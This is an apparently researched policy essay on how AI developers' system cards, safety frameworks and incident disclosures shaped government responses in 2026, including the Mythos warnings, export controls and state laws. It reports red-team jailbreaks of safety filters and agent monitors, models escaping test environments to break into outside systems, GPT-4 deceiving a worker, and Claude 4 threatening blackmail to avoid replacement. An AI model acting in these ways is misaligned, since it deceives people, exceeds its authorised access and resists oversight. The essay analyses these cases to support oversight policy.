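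These failures mean that officials cannot rely on market pressure to make developers disclose their worst news. The theory better supports laws that restore the conditions it depends on, for example by requiring particular tests, so that a company's silence cannot simply mean it never ran them, or by having outsiders verify the results. American law may limit this approach. Bommasani and colleagues note that courts are more likely to uphold a duty to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information than one that covers highly subjective matters. A test score is closer to purely factual information than a company's overall judgement of risk is.

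### What outsiders can do with a published claim

Once a developer puts a claim in writing, others can compare it with what the company later says and does. Charnock and colleagues count this record among the main benefits of disclosure. Bommasani and colleagues hope it will start a "race to the top", in which companies improve their safety practices because everyone can see who has fallen behind.

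Published claims help critics to be specific. Each of METR's two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report, for example, dealt with a single section. But outsiders who rely on published material can judge only what a company chooses to publish. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored companies on promises they had made to the US government, using only information the companies had released. The paper acknowledges that companies could therefore control their own scores, and that a company might have kept a promise without publishing evidence of it. Only one of the promises was about public reporting.

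The clearest successes came when outside testers had access to more than documents. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic and OpenAI also gave the British and American government institutes non-public versions of the filters that block harmful requests. The institutes' testers found several ways around them, including "universal jailbreaks", techniques that work for many different requests, and the companies used the findings to strengthen the filters. These cases are good evidence that outside checks improve safety, but weaker evidence that publishing a system card leads to such checks, because the testers depended on access that the companies chose to give. Researchers who test systems without an invitation may be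 taking a risk, because companies' terms of service often forbid safety research. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for legal protection for such research.

Some people in AI safety want outsiders to review system cards in an organised way. Reviewers would check each new card for errors, unsupported conclusions and alternative explanations of the results. They would ask a test's designers what they thought of the company's use of it, and send staff a list of improvements. This is partly meant to improve judgement inside the company. If a developer ever releases a catastrophically dangerous model, most of its employees may sincerely believe that it is safe, on evidence weaker than they realise, and an outside critic might notice the weakness first. Charnock and colleagues cite a 2005 finding that employees tend to perform better when they expect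 an audit. This finding makes the idea plausible but does not show that critical reviews change what AI companies decide.

Supporters of this plan expect the quality of the cards to fall as development speeds up and companies rely more on private evidence. As models become more dangerous, an honest account is also more likely to make a government intervene, which gives companies more reason to mislead. Criticism could make matters worse if a company that publishes a flawed card gets more blame than one that publishes nothing. Supporters therefore suggest that critics also press the less open companies for the same information.

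### Where the two views disagree about the facts

Both sides can accept that developers hold most of the evidence and have reasons to present it selectively. They disagree about how governments and outside testers respond. Four factual questions can help decide between the two views, although some answers would fit both. For example, a legislator might copy a company's threshold because they depend on the company, or because they compared the threshold with the alternatives and found it the best.

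| Question | What to expect if the documents steer governments | What to expect if they inform governments and invite checking |
|---|---|---|
| What moved governments to act? | Officials acted mainly on developers' accounts | Officials treated those accounts as a warning and looked for other evidence |
| Whose terms entered law? | Legislators copied companies' categories and thresholds | Legislators revised them or used other sources |
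| How accurate are the documents? | Outsiders find important errors and omissions, mostly in the developer's favour | Outsiders confirm most claims, and developers correct the rest |
| Did independent testing shrink or grow? | Governments accepted self-reports in place of independent tests | Published claims led governments and others to test more |

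## What governments acted on in 2026

The public record gives the exact dates of several steps governments took on AI in 2026, and some idea of what officials knew at the time. A timeline of these events can show whether a developer's account came before each step and whether officials had any other evidence when they acted.

An earlier case shows how much officials can depend on a developer for information. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack roughly 30 targets, with AI doing 80% to 90% of the tactical work, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Anthropic had discovered the campaign itself, spent ten days investigating it, banned the accounts and notified the victims. No government could have written the same report, because Anthropic held the record of what the attackers had asked Claude to do. Later that month the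 US House Homeland Security Committee asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify. Lawmakers took up the danger because a developer had reported it, though the report was of a real attack.

### The warnings about Mythos

The Mythos episode began on 26 March, when Fortune found a draft blog post about an unreleased model among nearly 3,000 unpublished files that Anthropic had left open to the public. In the draft, Anthropic called the model "far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" and predicted a wave of models that could exploit software flaws much faster than defenders could respond. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* that the company blamed human error for the leak and confirmed that some customers were already testing the model.

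US officials had probably heard about Mythos before the leak. *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos* (Nolan, Fortune, 2026) cites an Axios report that Anthropic had begun to warn them at least a month before 10 April. On 29 March Axios reported that Anthropic was privately telling top officials that the model made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely in 2026. The company also said it had briefed the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and CAISI, and had offered to help the government evaluate the model. It was unclear whether the government had accepted the offer, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

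On 7 April Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos Preview and announced Project Glasswing, which gave 11 partner organisations early access to the model to find and fix flaws in important software. The partners included Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and more than 40 other organisations received access. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in an operating system known for its security. Anthropic said it did not plan to make the model generally available.

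On the same day, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the chair of the Federal Reserve, Jerome Powell, met urgently in Washington with the heads of large American banks, including Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs. Bessent and Powell wanted to make sure the banks knew of the risks from Mythos and similar models and were protecting their systems, according to *Bessent, Powell warned bank CEOs about Anthropic model risks, sources say* (Azhar, Méndez and Thomas, 2026).

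The system card is very unlikely to have prompted this meeting, because Anthropic released it only that day. The private briefings are a more likely cause. Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) quotes a person close to the matter as saying that Anthropic had briefed senior officials on the model's abilities before its release. The date was also partly a matter of convenience, since most of the bank chiefs were already in Washington for other meetings. If the briefings did prompt the warning to banks, officials acted on an account that outsiders could not see, even though the system card was public.

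These officials had little reason to do Anthropic a favour. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon had responded by labelling it a supply-chain risk, and the two were fighting over the label in court. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) reported that some of its sources on the bank meeting thought Powell's presence showed that the concern was about the financial system and unrelated to that dispute. Kevin Hassett, the White House's national economic adviser, even gave the government some credit for Anthropic's caution, saying on Fox News that the company had agreed to hold the model back "until our officials have figured everything out". Anthropic's announcement mentioned discussions with officials but no such agreement.

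Officials could have found some conflicting evidence that week. AISLE, an AI security company, reported that openly available models could detect several of the flaws that Anthropic had highlighted. But AISLE's researchers already knew where the flaws were and gave the models only the relevant code. Spencer Whitman of Gray Swan, another security company, told Nolan that the hard part was locating a flaw among millions of lines of code and then verifying that an attacker could use it. Some analysts dismissed the limited release as marketing, but most agreed that AI had reached a dangerous level of hacking ability, so the dispute was mainly about how much more capable Mythos was than other models. Even an official who discounted everything Anthropic had said about Mythos would have had good reason to warn the banks, though perhaps not on that day.

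### How supervisors in other countries reacted

Financial authorities elsewhere reacted before any government had published tests of the model. Canada's Finance Ministry and central bank discussed it with bank executives on 10 April. By 12 April the Bank of England, the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, were in urgent talks with the National Cyber Security Centre, according to a Financial Times story cited in Reuters' *UK financial regulators rush to assess risks of Anthropic’s latest AI model* (2026). The Bank of England also put Mythos on the agenda for two regular meetings with the industry, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Set to Discuss Anthropic’s Mythos With Banks* (2026).

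The UK AI Security Institute published its own tests on 13 April. The next day, Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey still attributed the news to Anthropic. He told an audience at Columbia University that the company might have discovered how to "crack the whole cyber risk world open", according to Reuters' *BoE's Bailey sees major cybersecurity risks in new Anthropic model* (2026).

British ministers relied on the institute's evidence instead. On 15 April the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, and the security minister, Dan Jarvis, sent business leaders an open letter, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026). The letter mentions Anthropic only as the firm that had announced Mythos. It cites the institute's finding that Mythos was "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any model the institute had tested before, and its estimate that the abilities of leading models were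 now doubling every four months instead of every eight, as before.

Six days later the communications regulator, Ofcom, wrote to operators of essential services. The letter, *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI* (Black, 2026), cited the same tests but called the model "incrementally more capable" at exploiting flaws. The AI Security Institute had called the model a step up in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It had also warned that its simulated networks lacked active defenders, so it could not be sure that the model would succeed against well-defended systems. Neither the ministers nor Black passed on that warning. Government testing did not ensure that officials would describe the danger precisely, but it gave them a source that had no product to sell.

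The European Central Bank moved more slowly. On 15 April, its supervisors were still gathering information to ask banks how prepared they were, according to Reuters' *ECB to quiz bankers about risks of Anthropic's new AI model* (2026). They planned to ask through their regular contacts with bank staff and had not scheduled a special meeting with top management. The central bank had already made technology risk one of its priorities for 2026 to 2028.

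Some American agencies had less information than British ministers did. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that on 21 April CISA still had no access to Mythos, although other US agencies were using it. CISA had Anthropic's account from a briefing but could not test the model. A week later, California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which receives companies' reports under SB 53, issued a bulletin on the model, *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026). Much of the bulletin's description is Anthropic's own, and part of it came through Palo Alto Networks, a security company and Glasswing partner.

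In Britain, alarmed supervisors mostly reminded firms of existing rules. On 22 April a group of financial institutions convened by the Bank of England declared the sector "prepared", according to Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026). On 15 May the FCA, the Bank and the Treasury warned in a joint statement that leading models could already outdo a skilled practitioner at hacking. They told firms to find and fix flaws faster and to plan for disruption, but said they did not intend to set new expectations.

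Supervisors also asked Anthropic for more information. According to the law firm CMS's *AI and Cyber Risk* (2026), the company agreed, at Bailey's request, to brief members of the Financial Stability Board, an international body of central banks, finance ministries and regulators, on weaknesses in the financial system's cyber defences.

By the summer Bailey had broader evidence. In *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier* (Bailey, 2026), sent to the chair of Parliament's Treasury Committee on 9 July, he cited the UK institute's tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and information the Bank had received from the firms it supervises, the National Cyber Security Centre and AI companies. He wrote that Anthropic "claimed" to have identified 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software. He also explained that success in a simulation did not prove that a model could reliably attack well-defended targets,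 and that the cost of running the models might deter poorer attackers. Since nobody knew how quickly attackers would get access to such models, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee considered three scenarios.

Bailey also wrote that the Bank had focused on the subject "since the release of Anthropic's Mythos model". Anthropic therefore influenced when the Bank turned its attention to AI hacking, but three months later Bailey treated the company's figures as claims to weigh against other evidence.

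### The road to the executive order

The Trump administration had mostly opposed regulating AI developers, but in early May the press reported that it was also considering a broader measure, an executive order to have the government vet new models before their release. White House officials had described their early plans to executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI the week before, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

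Officials disagreed about how far to go. Some wanted the government to see new models first but not to have the power to block them. On 6 May, Hassett suggested a much stronger approach, saying future models might have to be "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). The FDA, or Food and Drug Administration, decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States. A day later, *Administration Mulls AI Regulation Executive Orders, but Substance in Flux* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that the White House was still debating which of several drafts to send to the president.

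President Trump issued the order on 2 June. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, a critical analysis, sets out how it works:

1. Developers ask the government whether a model they are building qualifies as a "covered frontier model". The National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after testing the model's hacking abilities with methods that the government keeps secret.
2. The developer gives the government access to a covered model for 30 days before it shares the model with other "trusted partners". Officials had first planned on 90 days, and the shorter period helped to win over sceptics in the industry.
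3. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners. The order does not define the term or specify how long these partners will have the model before the public does.

The whole scheme is voluntary, and the order explicitly rules out a mandatory licence. It instructs the Treasury and other agencies to work out the details with AI developers, and mentions no other group.

The order reflects Anthropic's warnings in some respects. Its test for a covered model concerns hacking, the danger Anthropic had stressed in April, and omits biological weapons and automated research, which also have thresholds in the company's framework. Its provision for giving trusted partners a model before the public resembles Anthropic's Project Glasswing, although OpenAI had a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber. But the NSA decides which models are dangerous enough to be covered, using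 the government's own tests rather than the developers' scale.

It is less certain that Mythos caused the order than the sequence of events suggests. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from a think tank that opposes many of the administration's policies, says Mythos triggered it. But the White House's cyber office had been discussing a related plan for the Pentagon to lead safety tests of AI before federal, state and local governments used it. One of two sources told Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) that this plan was in the works before Mythos was released. If so, some officials already wanted more government testing, and Mythos may have strengthened their case and won support for vetting models that the government did not intend to use.

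### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic announced Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, even one who worked for Anthropic in the United States. Anthropic had no quick way to separate foreign users from Americans, so it switched off both models for everyone.

The department acted after a warning from outside Anthropic. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, summarises public reports that a US company had told senior officials that researchers had found a way around the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* says the warning apparently came from Amazon. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, and its cloud business was a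 Glasswing partner, so the warning did not come from an independent assessor.

According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Anthropic responded that the weaknesses were minor and that other AI models shared them. The order still took effect, which is the strongest evidence from 2026 that a government will act contrary to a developer's account of its own model.

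The department rejected only part of that account. Officials doubted Anthropic's reassurances about its safeguards, but their fear of the underlying model was consistent with the company's warnings. Anthropic had been telling them for months that its Mythos models could find and exploit flaws in critical software, and a way around a safeguard matters much more if the model has dangerous abilities. One official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release, and that the models should stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences. This suggests that the abilities themselves worried the administration, not just the weakness in the safeguards.

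Officials may also have had their own test results. Capacity's *Anthropic Mythos test finds flaws in classified US government systems within hours* (2026), citing the Associated Press, reported on 24 June that Mythos had found vulnerabilities in highly sensitive government systems during a testing exercise. Paganini (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos AI broke into almost all NSA classified systems in hours*, attributes a similar account to Senate testimony and connects it to the order of 12 June. If officials had these results by then, they did not have to rely on a system card to know what the model could do. The public learned of the exercise only after the order, so it is hard to say how much the exercise influenced it.

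The department's reasons were even harder to establish because it used an "is-informed letter", a notice telling one company that it needs an export licence, which officials normally keep private. The department has often used these letters to restrict sales of computer chips to China. Mayer Brown calls it novel to treat an AI model as a controlled item, and notes that the department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely did not count as an export. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its powers.

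Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick began to ease the restrictions on 26 June, when he allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 after determining that "appropriate safeguards" were in place. *Anthropic's Mythos* (Kutler and Weldon, 2026) reports that he lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, subject to conditions the two sides had negotiated. Anthropic began to restore access the next day.

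### GPT-5.6 and the political explanation

On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners. The company said it had previewed the model's abilities to the government, which then asked for a limited release. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" on X and said the company had planned to make the model available to everyone. The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July, according to Axios.

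OpenAI gave officials information about its model, and they responded by requesting a restriction that the company did not want. OpenAI agreed, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The Center for American Progress argues that the export controls were an implicit threat to every other developer and made the system voluntary in name only. The administration reportedly finished its framework for the new system in early August and declined to publish it.

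Some observers think politics explains the action against Anthropic better than evidence does. The administration had been in conflict with the company since at least February, when the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk. Just Security said it was unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic's models, especially if other models had similar weaknesses. Transformer called the decision "entirely arbitrary" because it followed no formal testing process or agreed threshold. It could not tell whether the government was motivated by safety or by dislike of the company. The Center for American Progress pointed to the administration's record of using federal power against its opponents, but conceded that the action might have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

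Several events fit a real fear of AI hacking better than a campaign to crush Anthropic. Bessent and Powell took the company's warnings seriously in April, while the Pentagon was fighting it in court. By early May the White House was preparing guidance that would let agencies get around the supply-chain label and use Anthropic's new models. In June the administration restricted OpenAI's model as well, and it lifted the controls on Anthropic after 18 days. But the Pentagon dispute may still explain why Anthropic received a worldwide order and OpenAI received a request. Officials who distrusted Anthropic would also have been less likely to believe the company when it called a weakness minor.

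### Models that broke into outside systems

From July to September, developers disclosed that their models had entered other organisations' computer systems, mostly during tests. By late July the public knew that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Between 30 July and 9 September Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests, as it explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it.

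Governments and the public often learned of these events late. OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached a statistics website belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but waited a month to tell the Australian government, and then wrote to a general public inbox. It later apologised to Australia and said it should have shared its preliminary findings before finishing its investigation. Google waited nearly two months to tell the public about the Gemini incident, and did so only when the Wall Street Journal asked for comment. In *AI Goes Off Script*, published by the Center for European Policy Analysis, a think tank, Fischer and Presta (2026) use these cases to argue that companies now decide how, when and what to report.

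The law often leaves these choices to the companies. No US federal law clearly requires them to report such an incident. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From the beginning of 2027, laws in New York and Illinois will require reports within 72 hours, but they use essentially the same definition of an incident. Fischer and Presta conclude that none of the break-ins so far has clearly met that definition.

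The EU responded most directly. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the EU AI Office, which judged the report insufficient and began looking into the incident, according to Fischer and Presta. Reuters, relaying a Bloomberg report, said on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. OpenAI may not have had to report the incident. The AI Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as death, disruption of critical infrastructure or serious damage to property, and the attack on Hugging Face may not qualify. The Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it is not binding.

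The EU case supports the view that officials check developers' reports rather than simply accept them, since they received an account, found it inadequate and asked for more. The AI Office also had legal powers to demand information, which the Australian government apparently lacked when it received OpenAI's email. In the United States, the White House chose another agreement with the industry. At the end of September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord promising four layers of controls and audits.

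OpenAI published a technical report on the Hugging Face attack and let METR investigate it. The reaction of Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, was more cautious. On 23 July, he replied to a newspaper article about the attack that claimed the Bank's cyber defences were unsophisticated. His *Letter from the Governor to the Daily Mail* (Bailey, 2026) agreed that AI could seriously increase the risk of cyberattacks but called the claim about the Bank "totally wrong, unfounded and dangerous".

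### The evidence behind each decision

| Date in 2026 | Who acted, and how | Main evidence they probably had | How they treated the developer's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | US Treasury and Federal Reserve warned banks about Mythos | Anthropic's private briefings | Accepted the warning |
| 10–12 April | Canadian and British authorities held talks about Mythos | Anthropic's announcement | Treated it as a reason to find out more |
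| 15 April | UK ministers wrote to businesses | Tests by the UK AI Security Institute | Relied on the institute instead |
| 2 June | President Trump set up voluntary access to models before release | Anthropic's warnings and published British tests | Took up the danger but left measurement to the NSA |
| 12 June | US Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Another company's report of a weakness; possibly government tests | Rejected Anthropic's reassurances |
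| 26 June | US government asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 | OpenAI's private preview | Responded with more caution than OpenAI wanted |
| October–December | EU AI Office looked into the Hugging Face incident, and the Commission planned formal investigations | Companies' incident disclosures | Found OpenAI's report insufficient |

Developers usually supplied the first information, but several governments did not rely on it alone. The dates do not show how much the developers' information changed government decisions, partly because officials often know more than they publish. For example, the UK institute must have tested Mythos before 13 April, and it may have shared its results with the Bank of England while the Bank was preparing its meetings. If so, some of what looks like a response to Anthropic's announcement was a response to a government test.

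It is also hard to tell from the dates what would have happened without the announcement. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached a similar level of hacking ability, and the UK institute published tests of it the same month. Even if Anthropic had never mentioned hacking, British officials might have learned of the danger from those tests a few weeks later. The American meeting with the banks seems less likely to have happened without Anthropic's briefings, because it took place before OpenAI's model or any published government test could have prompted it.

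## How developers' risk categories and thresholds enter law

The new AI laws and developers' safety frameworks cover many of the same dangers, often in similar words. Legislators may have taken those words from developers, or both may have drawn on the same experts and earlier government documents. Comparing the texts and their dates helps distinguish these explanations.

### The categories side by side

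The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) names four "systemic risks" that every company signing its safety chapter must assess. They are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents; large-scale cyberattacks; loss of human control over a model; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful people.

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

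Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026. Its definitions and thresholds closely follow those in SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), so the table groups the three states.

| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | EU Code | California, New York, Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
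| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only by a model acting without meaningful oversight |
| Loss of human control | Yes | Research only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Automated AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes | As a cause of loss of control | No separate category |
| Mass manipulation | Preliminary tiers since March 2026 | Dropped in April 2025 | Since September 2025 | Yes | No |
| Murder, assault, extortion or theft by a model | No separate category | No separate category | No separate category | No separate category | Yes |
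| Discrimination, environmental harm | No | No | No | Companies must consider them | No |

Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control appear in nearly every column, but the state laws differ from the frameworks. For example, on a plain reading, SB 53's cyberattack category excludes attacks in which a human hacker directs a model, although Anthropic's warnings in 2026 were largely about such attacks.

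California's legislators shared OpenAI's main risk categories but set a much lower bar for harm. OpenAI defines "severe harm" as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage (quoted in Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*). SB 53's threshold is more than 50 people or more than $1 billion.

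### Who used the categories first

Developers published some of these categories before governments did. OpenAI's GPT-4 system card of March 2023 discussed weapons and cyberattacks, alongside bias, privacy and economic effects. Governments soon had lists of their own. In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, promised the White House that they would test for biological, chemical and radiological dangers, hacking ability and self-replication. Anthropic published its first safety framework in September. In October President Biden signed an executive order on models that could help non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks or evade human control. OpenAI published its framework in December.

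SB 53's list resembles the one in Biden's order at least as closely as it resembles any company's framework. The EU Code bases its four risks partly on a recital of the AI Act, which lists dangers that "international approaches" had identified. The grouping of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats comes from defence and civil protection, and is much older than these companies. But the early government lists were not fully independent of industry, since the White House had negotiated its commitments with the developers.

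The same experts also worked on more than one of these projects. Yoshua Bengio, who leads the international scientific review that California's advisers drew on, chaired one of the groups that drafted the Code's safety chapter. Marta Ziosi, a vice-chair, later co-wrote the Carnegie report on SB 53. Another vice-chair, Markus Anderljung, had worked with Google DeepMind staff on proposals for developers' reporting. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs and vice-chairs describe themselves as independent experts with experience in industry, academia and policymaking. When the same few specialists advise companies and governments, similar wording in company and government documents is weak evidence of copying.

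Some of the influence ran from law to companies. Google DeepMind added manipulation to its framework two months after the EU published its Code, and Anthropic introduced preliminary tiers for it the following March. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how companies change their frameworks, quotes a passage from xAI's June 2026 framework that matches a sentence of the Code almost word for word. The passage replaced a promise that outsiders could have checked, in which xAI said it would accept a model only if it was dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK.

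METR's *Safety and Security Framework* shows how hard it can be to assign authorship. METR wrote it as an example for a hypothetical developer, drawing mainly on a draft of the EU Code and secondarily on a list of elements common to developers' policies. A company that adopts the example will be using wording from a regulator, other companies and METR.

### Where the term "frontier model" came from

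Researchers spoke of models at "the frontier" before the term had a settled meaning. In July 2023 Anderljung and 23 co-authors, some of them at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, published *Frontier AI Regulation*. The paper used "frontier AI" to mean highly capable foundation models that could have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. (A foundation model is a general-purpose model that people can adapt to many tasks.) Later that month Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, which defined frontier models as those more capable than the most advanced existing models. The British government soon adopted the term, renaming its Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce and making frontier AI the subject of its summit at Bletchley Park that November.

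Other lawmakers used their own terms. Biden's order referred to "dual-use foundation models", and the EU's AI Act to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". California's vetoed SB 1047 would have regulated "covered models", although it would also have created a Board of Frontier Models. SB 53 then made "frontier model" a statutory term, and New York and Illinois use it too. President Trump's June 2026 order refers to "covered frontier models".

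The definition of "frontier model" changed as the term entered law. Anderljung and his co-authors used it for a model that might be dangerous. SB 53 applies it to any foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, whatever its abilities. That threshold came from Biden's executive order, where it determined which developers had to report to the government. Legislators thus combined a term that industry had helped to popularise with a threshold that the government had set.

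The word "frontier" still directs attention to the largest and newest models. California's legislators recognised this limit and wrote in SB 53 that smaller companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in future and might require another law.

### What legislators cited

SB 53 acknowledges that its main instrument, the published framework, came from developers. One of its findings states that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" the publication of frameworks as an industry best practice. The same finding adds that not all developers were reporting consistently or fully enough, and that the public needed mandatory, standardised reporting. The legislature therefore made the companies' format mandatory, which is the best evidence that developers' documents shaped a law.

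Evidence about the dangers themselves came from a wider range of sources. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis for a hearing on the bill, gives four examples of models trying to evade human oversight or cheat in tests, two of them from system cards. OpenAI's card for GPT-4 described how the model told a human worker that it was visually impaired so the worker would help it with a puzzle designed to block bots. Anthropic's card for Claude 4 described an experiment in which the model threatened to reveal an engineer's affair to avoid being replaced, which the committee called "even more troubling". The other two examples, of a model copying itself and of models cheating at chess, came from outside researchers. The GPT-4 example was also partly outside work, because the group that later became METR ran the test.

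On biological and chemical weapons, the committee cited a classroom exercise at MIT and a 2022 experiment in which researchers used a drug-design system to search for toxic molecules. It took its overall classification of risks from Bengio's international review, which also covered job losses, copyright and the environment. Legislators therefore knew about these other risks when they passed a bill limited to catastrophes, so developers' choice of topics cannot fully explain the bill's narrow scope.

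Lobbying better explains some of the bill's other limits. To meet opponents' concerns, its supporters removed independent audits that would have begun in 2030, raised the revenue threshold for a "large" developer from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Anthropic supported the bill, while several technology industry groups opposed it or asked for amendments.

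Expert reviews also use developers' findings, as the California Report did. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the latest edition of Bengio's review, notes that several developers added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that new models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. The companies themselves made that judgement about the risk.

### What the categories leave out

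Coggins and colleagues compared OpenAI's April 2025 framework with the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts more than 1,600 risks from published research into 24 categories. The framework gives priority to three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. The researchers found that it calls for evaluation of some risks in only three of the repository's categories. For another three, it calls for research but not systematic evaluation. For the other 18, which include discrimination, privacy, inequality and environmental harm, staff may choose whether to evaluate the risks.

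The count of 21 partly reflects how the catalogue divides risks. One category contains both weapons and cyberattacks, so two of OpenAI's three priorities fall largely within it. OpenAI also presents the framework as one of several parts of its safety work, and selects dangers that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. The comparison by Coggins and colleagues shows that officials would learn little about other risks from a law built around this kind of document, but it does not show that OpenAI ignores those risks.

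American state governments outside the few with frontier AI laws have had quite different concerns. In *Regulating AI* (2026), Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues examined all 18 reports that state AI committees had published. They compared the share of reports that mentioned each risk with the share of research documents that did in an earlier edition of the same catalogue.

| Risk | Research documents | State committee reports |
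|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 16% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 48% | 0% |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 25% | 11% |
| Environmental harm | 38% | 16% |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 41% | 44% |
| Lack of transparency | 33% | 50% |
| Unequal performance for different groups | 17% | 50% |

Only three of the 18 reports mentioned weapons or cyberattacks, though weapons and loss of control should have come near the top if developers' safety documents had set the agenda for these committees. Companies did have access to the process. In New Jersey, industry supplied 19 of the 35 outside participants. Across the states, the reports discussed the benefits of AI in more depth than the risks, which suggests that industry's influence had more to do with promoting the technology than with warning about it.

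The comparison is imperfect because many committees were mainly studying how their own state agencies might use AI, most of the reports predate the events of 2026, and the research documents were written to classify risks. Still, the results suggest that developers' categories reached state law through a few specialised bills, and that most state officials who studied AI in those years were concerned with other issues.

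### When a law refers to a company's own document

SB 53 requires a large developer to describe in its own framework the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous abilities, and to comply with that framework. The state neither chooses nor approves these thresholds. A developer can also meet the act's transparency report requirement by including the required information in a system card.

The EU Code is more demanding. Companies still write their own risk tiers, but the tiers must be measurable, be based on what a model can do, and include at least one that the model has not reached. A company must also explain why staying within its limits keeps risk acceptable, and allow a safety margin.

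The force of such a law depends on how precisely companies write their safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, and most scored near zero on committing to look for dangers not yet identified.

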